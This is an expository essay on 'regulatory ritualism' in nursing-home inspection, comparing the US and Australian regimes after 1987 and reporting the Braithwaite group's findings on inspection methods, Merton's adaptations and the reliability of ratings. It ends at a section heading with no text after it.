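# Regulatory ritualism in nursing-home inspection research

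## What nursing-home inspection is and what ritualism means

Regulatory ritualism means following the procedures a regulator prescribes while losing focus on the outcomes those procedures are meant to achieve. Australian social scientists developed the idea over two decades of observing nursing-home inspections in the United States, Australia and England. Nursing homes provide residential nursing care to frail old people, many of whom are too ill or confused to complain, and few of whom can leave. Governments in all three countries pay for much of this care and send inspectors to check it. The inspectors' main power over a home is financial, since a home that loses its public funding can seldom stay open.

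*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes a home in a large American city that illustrates ritualism. Inspectors had come because a paramedic complained that two nurses stood waiting for the ambulance after a resident's heart had stopped. After an earlier inspection, regulators had ordered the home to put goals into its care plans, the documents that set out what each resident needs and what staff will do about it. Staff complied by adding goals that were easy to reach. One resident's goal was "Will not put food items in purse 3 of 7 days in week." Another resident, whom staff considered upset and demanding, was to control this behaviour twice a day. At the same home, residents had been getting their evening sleeping pills at eight in the morning for three weeks, and nobody had filled in a medication sheet for a month. The inspectors thought the home should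 probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer for another home had recently given them a hard time over a different case and they did not want to go through that again.

### From the visit to the sanction

The American inspection is the most elaborate of the three. State agencies carry it out under requirements that the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets for every home that takes money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for the old and the poor. Inspectors, whom Americans now call surveyors, arrive unannounced. During the researchers' American fieldwork, from 1987 to 2006, a team usually had four to six members. Australia typically sent two inspectors and England one.

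The visit begins with a tour of the building. The inspectors then choose a sample of residents, interview them and read their charts, which are often thick. Braithwaite and colleagues observed that chart reading continued to take up most of the inspectors' time through successive reforms. If the tour turns up a resident with a black eye who is tied into a chair, an inspector checks the chart for a reason for the restraint and a doctor's approval of it, a nurse's note explaining the eye, and an entry every two hours showing that staff untied the resident. Inspectors also observe some things directly. One follows the medication round and counts mistakes, which should not exceed 5 per cent, while another checks the temperature of refrigerators and tap water. Inspectors generally wrote up a complaint they had heard in an interview only if they could find a document to support it.

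When the team agrees that a home has failed a requirement, it records a deficiency. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026), the current federal instructions, uses the word for any failure to meet a condition of taking part in the public programmes. The team then holds an exit conference with the home's managers. In the fieldwork years, ten to twenty people sat round a table and heard about the deficiencies but almost nothing about the requirements the home had met. The meeting is more guarded today. According to a summary of the federal guidance by LeadingAge, an association of care providers, the conference is a courtesy at which inspectors present preliminary findings, and they should not discuss how serious a finding is unless residents are in immediate jeopardy.

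That phrase comes from a grid that federal regulators introduced in 1995. Its vertical axis is severity, with four levels: potential for minimal harm, potential for more than minimal harm, actual harm, and immediate jeopardy, where the deficiency has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death. Its horizontal axis is scope, which is whether the deficiency is isolated, part of a pattern, or widespread.

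The home replies with a plan of correction, which states what it will do about each deficiency and by what date. The state agency or CMS has to approve the plan. During the fieldwork, supervisors at a regional office judged the plan, rather than the inspectors who had seen the problem, and normally nobody checked afterwards that the home had carried it out. Plans of correction are still a concern, and CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7* (2026) include new guidance on what makes one acceptable, which CMS wrote in response to a recommendation from the government's inspector general.

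Sanctions range from compulsory staff training and a state monitor, through fines and a stop on payment for new residents, to a temporary manager or expulsion from Medicare and Medicaid. State agencies recommend a sanction and the federal agency makes the final decision, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from HHS, the department that includes CMS. The grid limits that decision. According to *Guide Enforcement and Remedies for Nursing Homes* (2021), a digest of the federal manual by the advocacy group NursingHome411, the regulator must choose at least one sanction from a middle category for actual harm. For immediate jeopardy, it must install a temporary manager, expel the home, or both.

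This appears to be less severe in practice than on paper. Braithwaite and colleagues estimated that inspectors left at least nine in ten of the failings they detected out of their reports, and that most of those they did report required only a plan of correction. The first figure is a judgement by observers, since nobody keeps a register of unrecorded failings. Federal data support the general picture, though. In 2003, federal enforcement produced 1,979 proposals for fines and 209 actual fines. A home that had fixed the problem by the time inspectors returned usually avoided a fine.

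Australian inspectors worked differently in the years when the group studied them most closely. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, describe teams of two or three who spent an average of six and a half hours in a home. The team usually met the next day to go through the standards one at a time. For each standard, it listed the evidence for and against the home and agreed on a rating of "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". It then went back to the home to explain the ratings and hear any evidence against them. The American teams had no comparable discussion of the requirements they ticked as met.

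### Inputs, processes and outcomes

What an inspector looks for depends on the kind of standard. A regulator could use any of three kinds to prevent pressure sores, the wounds that develop when a person who cannot move lies or sits too long in one position. An input standard, in the narrow sense, requires resources, such as a certain number of nurses on each shift or special mattresses. A process standard requires procedures, such as turning every resident at risk every two hours and recording it. An outcome standard requires that residents do not develop avoidable sores and leaves the method to the home. The nursing-home studies mostly use a simpler contrast between inputs and outcomes, and count required procedures and paperwork as inputs.

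Inputs and processes appeal to regulators because they are easy to check. An inspector can count nurses and read a turning chart in minutes, whereas deciding whether a sore was avoidable takes clinical judgement and investigation. But a chart can record turning that did not happen. Braithwaite and colleagues report a 2003 study in which Barbara Bates-Jensen and colleagues compared charts with observed care. Staff had charted two-hourly turning for 95 per cent of the residents at risk of sores, but observation showed that 78 per cent of residents were not moved even every three hours.

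Outcome standards are also open to ritualism. If regulators only count pressure sores, managers know the count before the inspection and can have records of when residents were turned ready to show that the sores were nobody's fault. They can also manipulate the count. Under the American system of the time, only sores on low-risk residents triggered a review, and many homes reported plenty of sores among high-risk residents and none among the others.

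Braithwaite and Braithwaite also make a separate distinction between rules and standards. In their usage, a rule names an action (in circumstance X, do Y), while a standard names a value or a goal and leaves the action open. "Turn the resident every two hours" is a rule, and "respect the resident's dignity" is a standard. Inspectors call both standards, and regulations mix the two.

To compare these approaches, the researchers needed a way to tell good ratings from bad ones, so they borrowed two terms from measurement, reliability and validity. Ratings are reliable if two inspectors who visit the same home independently give it the same ratings, and the degree of agreement is called inter-rater reliability. A rating is valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is the quality of residents' care and lives. Braithwaite and Braithwaite illustrate the difference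 with a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives consistent but wrong measurements.

Ten inspectors reading the turning charts would agree almost perfectly that the home turned its residents, and all ten would be wrong. So a regulator who has inspectors check the same documents can get them to agree completely and still learn very little about the care. Inconsistent ratings are also a problem. If ratings of the same conduct vary with the inspector, they cannot all be right, and a home rated worse than its neighbour for that conduct has a fair complaint.

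### Merton's scheme and the definition of ritualism

The term "ritualism" comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, Merton (1938) set out to explain why people break rules without attributing it to their biological drives. He argued that a culture gives its members goals and approved means of pursuing them. The two can vary independently, and a person can accept one without the other. Merton derived five adaptations from the possible combinations. Braithwaite and colleagues later applied these to nursing homes, replacing the culture's goals with the regulator's goals and the approved means with the regulator's procedures.

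| Adaptation | Goals | Means | In a nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Accepts | Accepts | Shares the regulator's aims and follows the recommended path |
| Innovation | Accepts | Rejects | Shares the aims and finds its own way to them |
| Ritualism | Rejects or drops | Accepts | Follows the procedures and has lost the aims |
| Retreatism | Rejects | Rejects | Has given up on both, as in some of the worst homes |
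| Rebellion | Replaces | Replaces | Works to other aims by other means |

Merton was chiefly interested in innovation, which in that paper mostly means fraud and crime. He argued that Americans learn to want wealth, but many have no legitimate way to get it, so some use illegitimate ones. He gave ritualism a few sentences. In a ritualistic group, activities that began as means become ends in themselves, and people forget the original purpose. Merton's example is the bureaucrat. Individuals become ritualists when they have absorbed the rules so thoroughly that they keep obeying them after giving up on a goal they can't reach.

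Braithwaite and colleagues say they apply Merton's model "with only a little distortion", but the distortion matters in places. Merton's innovator is typically a cheat, while theirs may be an excellent manager who has found a better way to keep residents well than the regulations prescribe. Merton explains ritualism by frustration and strict upbringing, but a nursing home may slide into it, for example, because inspections reward paperwork or because it has too few staff to do what the paperwork describes.

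Their definition keeps Merton's structure. A home is ritualistic when it accepts regulators' procedures but ends up "losing all focus on achieving the goals or outcomes themselves". A home can be ritualistic without lying. The goal about food in the purse was a real goal in a real care plan, and the resident may well have met it. Ritualism shades into falsification with the turning charts, because staff recorded care that residents had not received. Inspectors were also ritualistic when they thought a home should probably close and then went through the motions of enforcement. The 2007 book catalogues rituals among regulators, politicians and researchers as well as care staff.

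Ritualism is hard to detect because it has the same entry as conformity under means in the table. An inspector who checks only whether a home followed the procedures will get the same result from a home that cares about its residents and from one that has stopped caring. To tell them apart, the inspector must look at the residents. Researchers have a similar difficulty because they cannot observe a loss of focus directly. They infer it from gaps between the record and the care, but a gap can have other causes, including overwork. Losing "all focus" is also a strong condition, and few homes can have met it in every area of their work. Merton cautioned that the categories describe how people act in particular situations, and that the same person may shift between them. Similarly, a home can be ritualistic about care plans and quite serious about fire safety.

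### Responsive regulation and the researchers

The group already had a theory of enforcement when it began studying nursing homes, and the fieldwork helped develop that theory. Ayres and Braithwaite set it out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which drew on the nursing-home data. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion and advice at the base, warnings and fines higher up, and loss of the licence at the top. In *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation*, Healy and Braithwaite (2006) advise regulators to try persuasion first, move up the pyramid to secure compliance, and be willing to come back down. Punishing everyone from the start antagonises managers who would have cooperated, but persuasion is easy to ignore without the threat of penalties. How well persuasion works depends partly on the manager's stance towards the regulator, which Valerie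 Braithwaite later called a motivational posture.

The American grid of 1995 ties the sanction to the seriousness of the past failing, whereas the pyramid ties it to what the home does next. The argument for the grid is that discretion lets inspectors go easy on bad homes, and Congress had wanted enforcement that was harder to escape. Braithwaite and colleagues argue that it backfired. The average number of deficiencies recorded per home fell from 8.8 in 1995 to 4.9 in 1997, which they attribute to inspectors trying to spare homes automatic penalties and themselves the appeals. The totals alone could equally mean that care had improved, but the researchers base their explanation on having watched inspectors avoid triggering the penalties, for instance by recording a repeated failing under a different number so that it would not count as a repeat.

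The core members of the group were John Braithwaite, a criminologist, and Valerie Braithwaite, a social psychologist, both at the Australian National University, and Toni Makkai, who by 2007 directed the Australian Institute of Criminology. Diane Gibson, David Ermann, Ann Jenkins and others joined them for parts of the work. The group was involved in the regulation it studied. The Australian health department was among its funders, and the two Braithwaites advised the Australian government on nursing-home regulation in each of three decades. Inspectors sometimes asked the researchers what they had seen, and by the researchers' own account in the book, the answers occasionally changed a rating. At the end of one American visit, John Braithwaite asked why such a high rate of medication errors did not count as a more serious failure. The inspectors realised that it should have and ran upstairs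 after the administrator to rewrite the report.

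## Two countries rewrite their rules in 1987, and a study compares them

In 1987 the United States and Australia both rewrote the rules for their nursing homes after years of scandals and official inquiries. Reformers in both countries complained that inspectors paid too much attention to a home's equipment and paperwork and too little to how its residents lived. Congress kept the detailed federal requirements, added more and gave regulators stronger penalties. The Australian government instead took over inspection from the states and replaced their rules with 31 short standards.

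### What Congress changed

The federal government began setting standards for nursing homes in 1965, when it created Medicare and Medicaid. The system grew after disasters. In 1970 a fire in a new Ohio home killed 32 residents and food poisoning in a Baltimore home killed 36, and two years later Congress agreed to pay the full cost of state inspections. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements, according to Braithwaite and Braithwaite, and some states had two or three times as many of their own. A revision that year cut the federal total to 357, but the 1987 law soon raised it again.

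Nursing homes complained that the rules were rigid. In 1982 the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), the federal agency that later became CMS, proposed to inspect homes with good records less often and to let states accept a private body's accreditation in place of an inspection. Consumer groups opposed the proposal, and Congress blocked any change until the Institute of Medicine, which advises the federal government on health, had studied the matter. In *Improving the Quality of Care in Nursing Homes*, the Institute of Medicine (1986) recommended more regulation.

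The people its committee consulted believed that homes had become cleaner and safer since 1974. The committee was much less happy with enforcement. Federal procedures aimed to help homes improve, and a poor home could take advantage of this by correcting its deficiencies before the inspectors returned and slipping back soon afterwards. Some homes stayed open for long periods this way.

HCFA resisted the committee's recommendations. But a consumer group, the National Citizens' Coalition for Nursing Home Reform, got care providers and health professionals to agree on a common position, and Congress put the reform into the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1987 (OBRA). The Act raised staff training requirements, gave residents new rights and made each home responsible for monitoring its own quality of care. It also gave regulators a wider choice of sanctions and less freedom to overlook serious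 failings.

The Act also introduced a standard assessment of every resident. The home's own staff had to record each person's condition on a national form, the Minimum Data Set, using codes for items such as restraints and the severity of pressure sores. The assessment was supposed to lead to a better care plan. In time, regulators also used the codes to choose which residents inspectors should examine, and the government used them to help set its payments to the home.

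OBRA's new inspection procedure began in October 1990, and its tougher enforcement rules followed only in 1995. Braithwaite and Braithwaite welcomed the new requirement that inspectors interview residents properly and meet the residents' council. Inspectors also had three times as many worksheets to fill in.

Some of what followed was plainly good for residents. Braithwaite and colleagues report that American homes physically restrained 42 per cent of their residents in the late 1980s and 4 per cent by the mid-2000s. Such changes are hard to credit to any single provision. *The OBRA-87 Nursing Home Regulations and Implementation of the Resident Assessment Instrument* compared care in 254 homes in 1990 and 1993, but had to treat the assessment and the rest of the Act as one package because they were introduced together.

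### Australia's 31 standards

Before 1987, Australian state inspectors concentrated on inputs such as staffing levels and the linen in the cupboards. The federal government paid for much of the care, and in 1981 its own Auditor-General reported that it was failing to ensure value for money. Consumer groups invited residents and relatives to phone in and describe neglect. A Senate inquiry in 1985 printed colour photographs of residents' pressure sores and recommended that the federal government take over inspection. In March 1987, proprietors lost a court case in which they argued that the government could not attach such far-reaching conditions to its payments.

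Federal officials negotiated the new standards with the states, the industry, the professions, unions and consumer groups. They grouped the 31 standards under seven objectives: health care, social independence, freedom of choice, a homelike environment, privacy and dignity, variety of experience, and safety. One standard was that staff respect residents' dignity. Another was that residents "are enabled and encouraged to maintain control of their financial affairs".

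The broad wording made agreement possible, but critics dismissed the standards as "motherhood statements", and the researchers at first agreed with the critics. Braithwaite and Braithwaite recall being embarrassed when they described the standards to American regulators, and they assured the regulators that Australia would soon add proper guidelines. Inspectors had only a 20-page guide to the key issues and what to look for.

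The government marketed these as outcome standards, although many of them, including the one about money, describe what staff should do. The researchers came to think that the wording mattered less than how inspectors used it. The definitions of the three ratings directed inspectors to the residents:

| Rating | What the inspectors had to conclude |
|---|---|
| Met | Residents are experiencing the quality of life and care that the standard describes |
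| Action required | Most residents enjoy the standard in full and the rest suffer no significant harm, or all residents substantially enjoy it and the home is dealing with minor concerns |
| Urgent action required | At least one resident is suffering abuse, neglect, denial of rights or other significant harm |

A home with an excellent written policy on privacy would therefore fail if its residents had no privacy. Inspectors judged whether a home was homelike by asking residents whether they felt free to put up their own mementos, and whether there was a pleasant place to talk with friends or a garden they could use. Residents could also use the standards. One man cited them to insist on his freedom to hire a prostitute, and the inspectors accepted that this was what freedom of choice meant to him.

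Inspectors then had to defend their ratings to the home. One "negotiation meeting" the researchers watched lasted five hours, because the two sides also discussed what the home should do next. Until 1990 the inspectors wrote a justification for each of the 31 ratings, and their reports often ran to more than 50 typed pages. After that they wrote one statement for each of the seven objectives, which cut reports to about ten pages.

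There are signs that homes changed. Between 1986 and 1991, the share of homes with a residents' committee rose from 3 to 90 per cent in Queensland and from 34 to 81 per cent in South Australia. A committee can be a formality. *Regulation and Reform* (1993), a paper from the same research project, credits the inspections with making managers more committed to residents' rights and giving residents more of a say, but it calls the progress precarious.

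### How the researchers gathered their evidence

The project began in 1987 as a comparison of Australia, the United States, Britain and Japan. For the quantitative part, which was Australian, the researchers drew a stratified random sample, dividing the country's homes into groups and sampling at random within each. They interviewed the director of nursing, who runs an Australian home, in 410 homes, a response rate of 96 per cent. Government inspectors completed questionnaires on 406 of these homes. Two years later, after a second inspection, the researchers surveyed the homes again, so they could test whether a manager's attitude or an inspector's behaviour predicted how well the home later complied.

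The researchers also interviewed proprietors and held discussion groups with staff. In another 50 homes, nurses working for the project rated the home independently at the same time as the official team. The researchers chose these homes to fill quotas for features such as size and ownership, because the inspectors were already busy with the main sample.

The American research was ethnographic, meaning the researchers watched people at work and talked to them at length. They made 14 trips between 1987 and 2006 and visited 26 states, with 80 per cent of the country's nursing-home beds. They wanted to include all 20 of the largest states, but Pennsylvania refused. They relied on federal statistics and other people's studies for numbers.

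| Evidence | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Managers interviewed with a questionnaire | 410, with a follow-up after two years | No equivalent survey |
| Inspections observed, 1988–1993 | 59 | 44 |
| Inspections observed by 2006 | 69 | 52 |
| Where they observed | Every state and territory except the Northern Territory | 25 states, with 22 of the 52 inspections in Chicago |
| Inspectors | 191 inspectors and programme managers answered a questionnaire | 162 state inspectors observed and interviewed |

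State officials usually decided which American inspections the researchers could attend, and they had an incentive to choose a competent team and a presentable home. The researchers tried to avoid this bias in Chicago by watching every inspection in the city during four periods they chose themselves, one of three weeks and three of one week. They had picked Chicago mainly because it was cheap and convenient, since two of them held visiting posts there. They got to know 22 of the city's 23 inspectors, partly by driving to nursing homes with them and going to their parties, and they also took the inspectors' training courses.

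Observation on this scale affected the inspections themselves. Officials came to call the 410 Australian homes "Braithwaite homes". Managers sent inspectors memos complaining that they were too slow and were holding up the research. One director of nursing was angry because she believed that her inspection had been timed solely to suit the study.

### Two kinds of inspection

American inspections took much more time. HCFA found in 1990 that inspectors spent an average of 156 working hours on site for each annual visit. An Australian team of two or three people spent between 13 and 20 hours, at six and a half hours each. American homes were larger, with an average of 107 residents, while the median Australian home had 38 beds. Inspectors therefore spent about an hour and a half per resident in American homes and between 20 and 30 minutes in Australian ones. This comparison is rough because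 it mixes an average with a median and leaves out return visits, which were more frequent for Australian homes in trouble.

Staff in American homes did not know when the inspectors would come. Braithwaite and colleagues often saw them hurry out with brooms, sponges and clean laundry when the team appeared in the car park. On the tour, an inspector might tell the nurse beside her that a resident's nails needed attention or that a bed was rusting. Staff seldom argued, and good managers had such problems fixed before the team left. Few of these problems appeared in the report, so the statistics understated the benefit of inspections.

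After the tour, the American inspectors spent most of their time on charts. But a nurse on the team who was worried about a pressure sore would often watch staff treat it, and sometimes found that it was worse than the chart said or that poor technique was spreading an infection. Australian inspectors almost never did this. When residents asked nurses on Australian teams to look at their sores, the researchers saw the nurses decline and instead check that the care plan covered the pain. The Australians also did not follow the medication round to count mistakes.

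The American team divided the requirements among its members and met each evening to pool their findings. They warned the manager about anything that might become a deficiency, so that nothing in the exit conference would be a surprise. The warnings were partly a courtesy, but they also produced better information, because staff would explain problems in private that they would not discuss in front of their superiors. If the final news was good, the staff waited until the inspectors had left to celebrate.

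Residents had more trouble being heard. During a 1990 inspection in Oklahoma, a resident said her greatest concern was the woman next to her at lunch, who cried. She thought the woman was hungry and could not bear the long wait for food, and suggested that staff feed her first. The inspector did not write this down. The researchers went to look at mealtime and found the woman crying loudly. She told them she was hungry and the food took too long to come.

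Australian inspectors relied more on conversations like this one. They chose residents who could talk and whose situation had worried them on the tour, then used the records to follow up what they had heard. One inspector liked to watch shift handovers because they showed whether staff thought of the residents as individuals and whether they used the notes. Australian inspectors differed from the American teams only in degree, though. Braithwaite and colleagues saw inspectors in every country give residents' testimony little weight.

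Australian homes usually had notice of a visit, which gave them time to prepare, though homes with a bad record could expect unannounced visits. The inspectors' advantage came after the visit, when a home with failings had to agree on a plan of action. If the failings were serious, the inspectors went back to see whether the plan had worked. About half of these homes got a second return visit.

### How far the comparison holds

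The two countries differed in much more than their rules. Religious and charitable bodies ran more than 60 per cent of Australian homes, while most American homes belonged to for-profit companies, many of them chains. Nurse aides, who might have only 75 hours of training, gave over 90 per cent of the hands-on care in American homes, and their turnover was about 100 per cent a year. With turnover that high, staff will probably struggle to get to know residents under any set of rules.

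The courts may also partly explain the American reliance on paperwork. A New York inspector told the researchers that inspectors lost credibility with the home and with a judge when they relied on a resident whose account might be shaky. Charts were therefore safer evidence if the home was going to appeal. Braithwaite and Braithwaite trace the formality of American enforcement to a distrust of government that leads courts and interest groups to limit officials' discretion. If they are right, inspectors in an American state that adopted the 31 standards might soon have gone back to using charts. Payment also encouraged paperwork, since a home that documented its residents' illnesses thoroughly could claim more money for them.

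The two systems also differed in age. The Australian one was new when the researchers collected their best data. Idealistic officials had designed it, the industry had helped to write it, and 93 per cent of directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. The American system had been accumulating requirements and habits since the 1960s. Braithwaite and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s Australian officials were treating the standards as a minimum and many inspectors had lost heart, so the difference in age may explain part of the contrast between the two countries.

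The researchers reply that the countries were alike in important ways. In both, care had moved from public and charitable institutions to private companies, and in 2000 both spent between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent of national income on long-term care. They also argue that regulation created some of the differences in the American industry. Fire-safety rules, compulsory specialist consultants and growing documentation requirements made small homes uneconomic, and hundreds of owner-operators closed. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the size of American homes as a separate cause. It also means that nobody can isolate the effect of the rules by holding the industry constant.

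Comparing Australia before and after its inspections changed avoids some of these problems, because its nursing-home owners and courts stayed much the same. By 1991 directors of nursing said that they involved residents more in decisions and were less committed to restraining people who might hurt themselves. The directors were describing their own conduct to researchers partly funded by the regulator, but their accounts are consistent with the spread of residents' committees. The case against the American system relies more on what a few observers saw, and they made over two-fifths of their observations in one city.

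Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that their central claim, that Australian inspectors were much more consistent than American ones, "may simply not be true". They believe it because their observations agree with the available figures. American researchers had also sent two teams to the same home and compared the results, and those teams had agreed far less often than the Australians did.

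## Why broad standards were rated more consistently than detailed rules (1991–1995)

The Australian evidence in that comparison comes from a test in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. In *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services*, Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues (1991) reported very strong support for the reliability of the ratings, though they had doubts about some of the standards. They had not expected this result, because they had shared the critics' doubts about the 31 standards and could not see how two people would agree on whether staff respected residents' dignity.

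### The Australian test

Thirty official teams took part, and two senior nurses acted as the independent raters. A nurse and a team visited each home together, but guidelines barred them from discussing the standards with each other during the visit. The joint visit spared the home a second inspection and gave it no time to fix problems between the two ratings. The nurse had to do the work of two or three inspectors, so she generally arrived first and left last. The researchers told the nurses to favour homes with problems, because these offered more chances to disagree. Homes in the test met an average of 18 of the 31 standards, compared with 23 for all homes.

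Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared the two sets of ratings three times. At the first comparison, neither side knew what the other had decided. The second came after the two sides had explained their reasons to each other and had a chance to change their ratings. The third came after the team had returned to the home to hear its objections.

In the blind comparison, the two sides gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes, rising to 94 per cent after they talked. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score across all the standards was 0.93 blind and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement. About half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the other half because they interpreted the standard differently.

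### Why percentage agreement can mislead

Two inspectors who pass nearly every home will agree most of the time, even if neither can recognise a bad one. The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement that would occur by chance, given how often each inspector passes homes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, two inspectors rate the same 100 homes on two standards.

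| Invented figures | Standard that nearly all homes pass | Standard that half the homes pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both inspectors pass the home | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 0 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

The inspectors agree on 90 homes in both columns. But in the first column, each inspector failed five homes and no home was failed by both, so whether one of those homes failed depended on which inspector it had.

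Real data show the same effect. *Inter-rater reliability of nursing home quality indicators in the U.S* compares assessments by research nurses with those by the homes' own nurses. For urinary tract infections, which affected about 8 per cent of residents, the nurses agreed 89.1 per cent of the time but kappa was only 0.45. For incontinence, which affected 62 per cent, agreement was only slightly higher at 91.4 per cent, yet kappa was 0.78.

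The Australian ratings score well on this measure. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes were rated "met", and the two sides agreed on failing ratings as readily as on passing ones. Braithwaite and colleagues report kappas of 0.77 to 0.89 for "homelike environment" and 0.83 to 0.87 for the standard on restraint.

### The American studies

Braithwaite and Braithwaite compared these results with three American evaluations from the 1980s in which two teams visited the same homes. In Wisconsin, federal inspectors followed state inspectors. In New York and Massachusetts, an independent team worked alongside the state team. In Tennessee, both teams came from the state's own inspection department.

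| Study | Homes | Time between visits | How far the citations overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | 30.5 days on average | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies that either cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of what the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies found |

These percentages are not comparable with the Australian ones because the American figures cover only failings, while the Australian figures cover every rating, including passes. If each Wisconsin home faced 500 requirements, there would be 10,000 judgements in all. The teams disagreed on about 400, so their raw agreement would be 96 per cent, higher than Australia's, but kappa would be only about 0.13.

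Agreement in the Australian test can also be measured by failings alone. An average home there fell short on 13 standards. If the two sides agreed on 88 per cent of all ratings, as they did for "homelike environment", then both recorded about three-quarters of the failings that at least one of them recorded. That is still better than 58 per cent, but the gap is much smaller than the one between Australia and Wisconsin.

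In the American studies, the overlap was also greater where the visits were closer together. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, but some of the disagreement in Wisconsin may reflect real changes in the homes over a month. The Braithwaites respond that homes normally correct deficiencies after an inspection, so a second team should find fewer, but in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more. A federal memorandum on the Wisconsin study also concluded that most of the deficiencies found in the second inspection had existed during the first, and that the state team should have caught them.

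The Wisconsin researchers had also tested a much simpler measure of their own, with just 11 criteria. Five two-person teams of nursing-home professionals used it to rate nine homes and reached a reliability of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this measure had almost no correlation (0.12) with the number of deficiencies that government inspectors cited. Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that American professionals could rate care consistently until they had to use the regulations. The Wisconsin evidence probably supports their case better than the comparison with Australia does, because it compares two methods within one American state. It is still indirect, because a low correlation between two measures does not show how consistent either of them is.

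### What inspectors did with a thousand rules

The Braithwaites begin their explanation with the number of rules. In most states, inspectors checked federal and state requirements together, more than a thousand in all. Nobody can keep that many in mind, so inspectors forgot some altogether and used others out of habit. One midwestern inspector estimated that teams there used 10 per cent of the state's rules repeatedly and never used most of the rest.

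Teams differed in which rules they used. One home administrator said that a nurse on the team meant nursing deficiencies and a pharmacist meant pharmacy deficiencies. Time pressure also affected ratings. The researchers saw one Chicago team find dietary problems that looked too serious to investigate properly before its deadline. The team rated every dietary requirement as met and left the problems for a dietician, who came two weeks later and failed the home on many of the same requirements.

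Inspectors usually noticed something that offended their general sense of good care and then looked for a rule to record it under, rather than working from the rules to the evidence. Restraining a resident improperly might breach separate rules on restraints, doctors' orders, residents' choice and freedom of movement. A team that found one of these rules would cite it and tick the others as met without discussing them. Another team might find three. One inspector admitted that a team might find no rule that fit and have to "mush it in" somewhere.

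Lawmakers wrote detailed rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but according to Braithwaite and Braithwaite, the rules increased it. An inspector with several rules to choose from could pick the one with the consequences she wanted.

Detailed instructions for checking each rule made ratings less consistent. When the new American inspection began in October 1990, inspectors had a set list of questions to ask residents. They started at the top, but time ran out or the resident got tired, so they guessed the later answers or skipped the questions. A state manager told the researchers that the state would "streamline" the procedure in its own way. Other states had to do the same, and each would cut different parts. An instruction that works well in a trial can fail in a real inspection because inspectors must also find time for 30 others.

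Random sampling had similar problems before federal regulators dropped it in 1990. Inspectors who met a neglected resident on the tour sometimes added that person to the sample, and others saved work by adding someone they had already interviewed over lunch. Inspectors who followed the procedure might leave out the worst case in the building. At one home with 80 residents, the researchers watched four nurses argue for 37 minutes over whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for sampling purposes.

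### How precision loses the aim

More inspectors might solve the workload problem, but the Braithwaites' other argument would apply even with unlimited staff. When regulators break a broad aim into parts that are easy to check, a home can satisfy the parts without achieving the aim. Suppose the aim is for residents to have something enjoyable to do, and the inspector ticks off each resident who attends an activity. Managers can then have sleeping residents wheeled in to raise the count, which makes the activity worse for those who are awake.

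Inspectors could lose sight of the aim in the same way. In the 1980s New York developed a set of health measures called Sentinel Health Events and tested whether inspectors applied them consistently. One measure required inspectors to judge from the chart whether a pressure sore was improving. One inspector also watched staff treat the sore and found that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators attributed the resulting disagreement to this inspector, who had done more than the instructions required. Checking the patient as well as the chart could therefore lower the reliability score even when it gave a more accurate result.

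A precise rule can also conflict with its own purpose. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which was against the rules. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either one would have been upsetting. The inspector let it pass but warned the managers that a colleague might not. An Australian inspector would only have had to ask what was best for the two residents, and any sensible colleague would probably have given the same answer.

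This is why the Braithwaites defend subjective standards. A nursing-home company complained that it served identical food in two homes but was rated "met" in one and "action required" in the other. The Braithwaites see no inconsistency if residents liked the food in one home but not in the other. Inspectors can agree on whether residents are satisfied with their food, even though they will never agree on what food is nice.

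The legal scholar Colin Diver had argued that a good rule should be simple, match its purpose, and be transparent, meaning that different readers understand it the same way. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that the Australian standards are not transparent, but argue that the inspection process can produce the consistency the wording lacks if inspectors must treat residents' views as the deciding evidence and discuss that evidence with each other and with the home. Two people given only the word "privacy" would probably disagree about what it means, but they are more likely to agree about whether a particular resident has the kind of privacy that matters to her.

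### Why everyone asked for more rules

Nursing homes complained constantly that there were too many rules, but they helped create them. When a home failed a vague standard that a similar home had passed, its owners protested to their industry association, which asked the government to make the standard more specific. Consumer groups supported the change because they thought regulators could never enforce a vague standard in court.

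Legislators could therefore please both sides with the same amendment, telling the industry that it made the rules fairer and consumer groups that it made them tougher. Many also believed that vague standards let inspectors avoid enforcing the law, and federal officials suspected the states of doing that. Lawyers distrusted vague wording by training, and the scientists who advised the government wanted every inspector to measure the same things in the same way. So one standard became two, and each of those might later become two or three more. By the 1980s, according to Braithwaite and colleagues, the Illinois code alone contained more than 5,000 regulations on the quality of care.

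The new rules were often as vague as the ones they replaced, because drafters defined one unclear term with several others. In 1984 an Illinois legislative commission reported that the state's regulations were too numerous, too vague and too detailed. The Braithwaites suspect that large companies benefit from this, since they can afford lawyers to navigate the rules. This is plausible, but the reliability studies do not test it.

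### Objections to the comparison

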